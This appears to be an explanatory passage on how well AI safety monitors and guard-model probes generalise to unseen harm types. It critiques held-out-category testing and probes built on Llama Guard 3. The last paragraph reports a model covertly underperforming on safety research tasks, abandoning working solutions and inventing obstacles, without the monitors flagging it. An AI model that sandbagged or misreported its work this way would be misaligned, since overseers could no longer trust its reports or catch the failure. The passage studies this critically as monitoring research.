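Good results on hidden types are still weak evidence that a monitor will detect a new harm. If it recognises ten hidden types out of ten, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for such types is about 26%. That figure assumes that future harms resemble a random draw from the same list, and there is little reason to think they will. People had already noticed and named the hidden types. Their examples usually come from the same dataset as the rest, so they share its style and length, and any patterns left by the model that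 wrote them.

The guard model may also have been trained on the hidden type already. Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories out of the training data for their small probes, which read the internal activity of Llama Guard 3. But that model's developers had already trained it on many kinds of harmful content, possibly including some of those ten. The result shows that new probes can use what an existing guard model has learned. It doesn't show whether the combination would detect a harm that neither was trained on. Developers weaken the test further if they keep trying designs until the monitor scores well on the hidden types, because they have then tuned it on all of them.

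Diario TI reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was still assessing whether its activation probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, which is why it uses a random 5% sample. A later OpenAI report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, says the model was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. Researchers noticed this behaviour, which OpenAI's monitors did not flag as misalignment.
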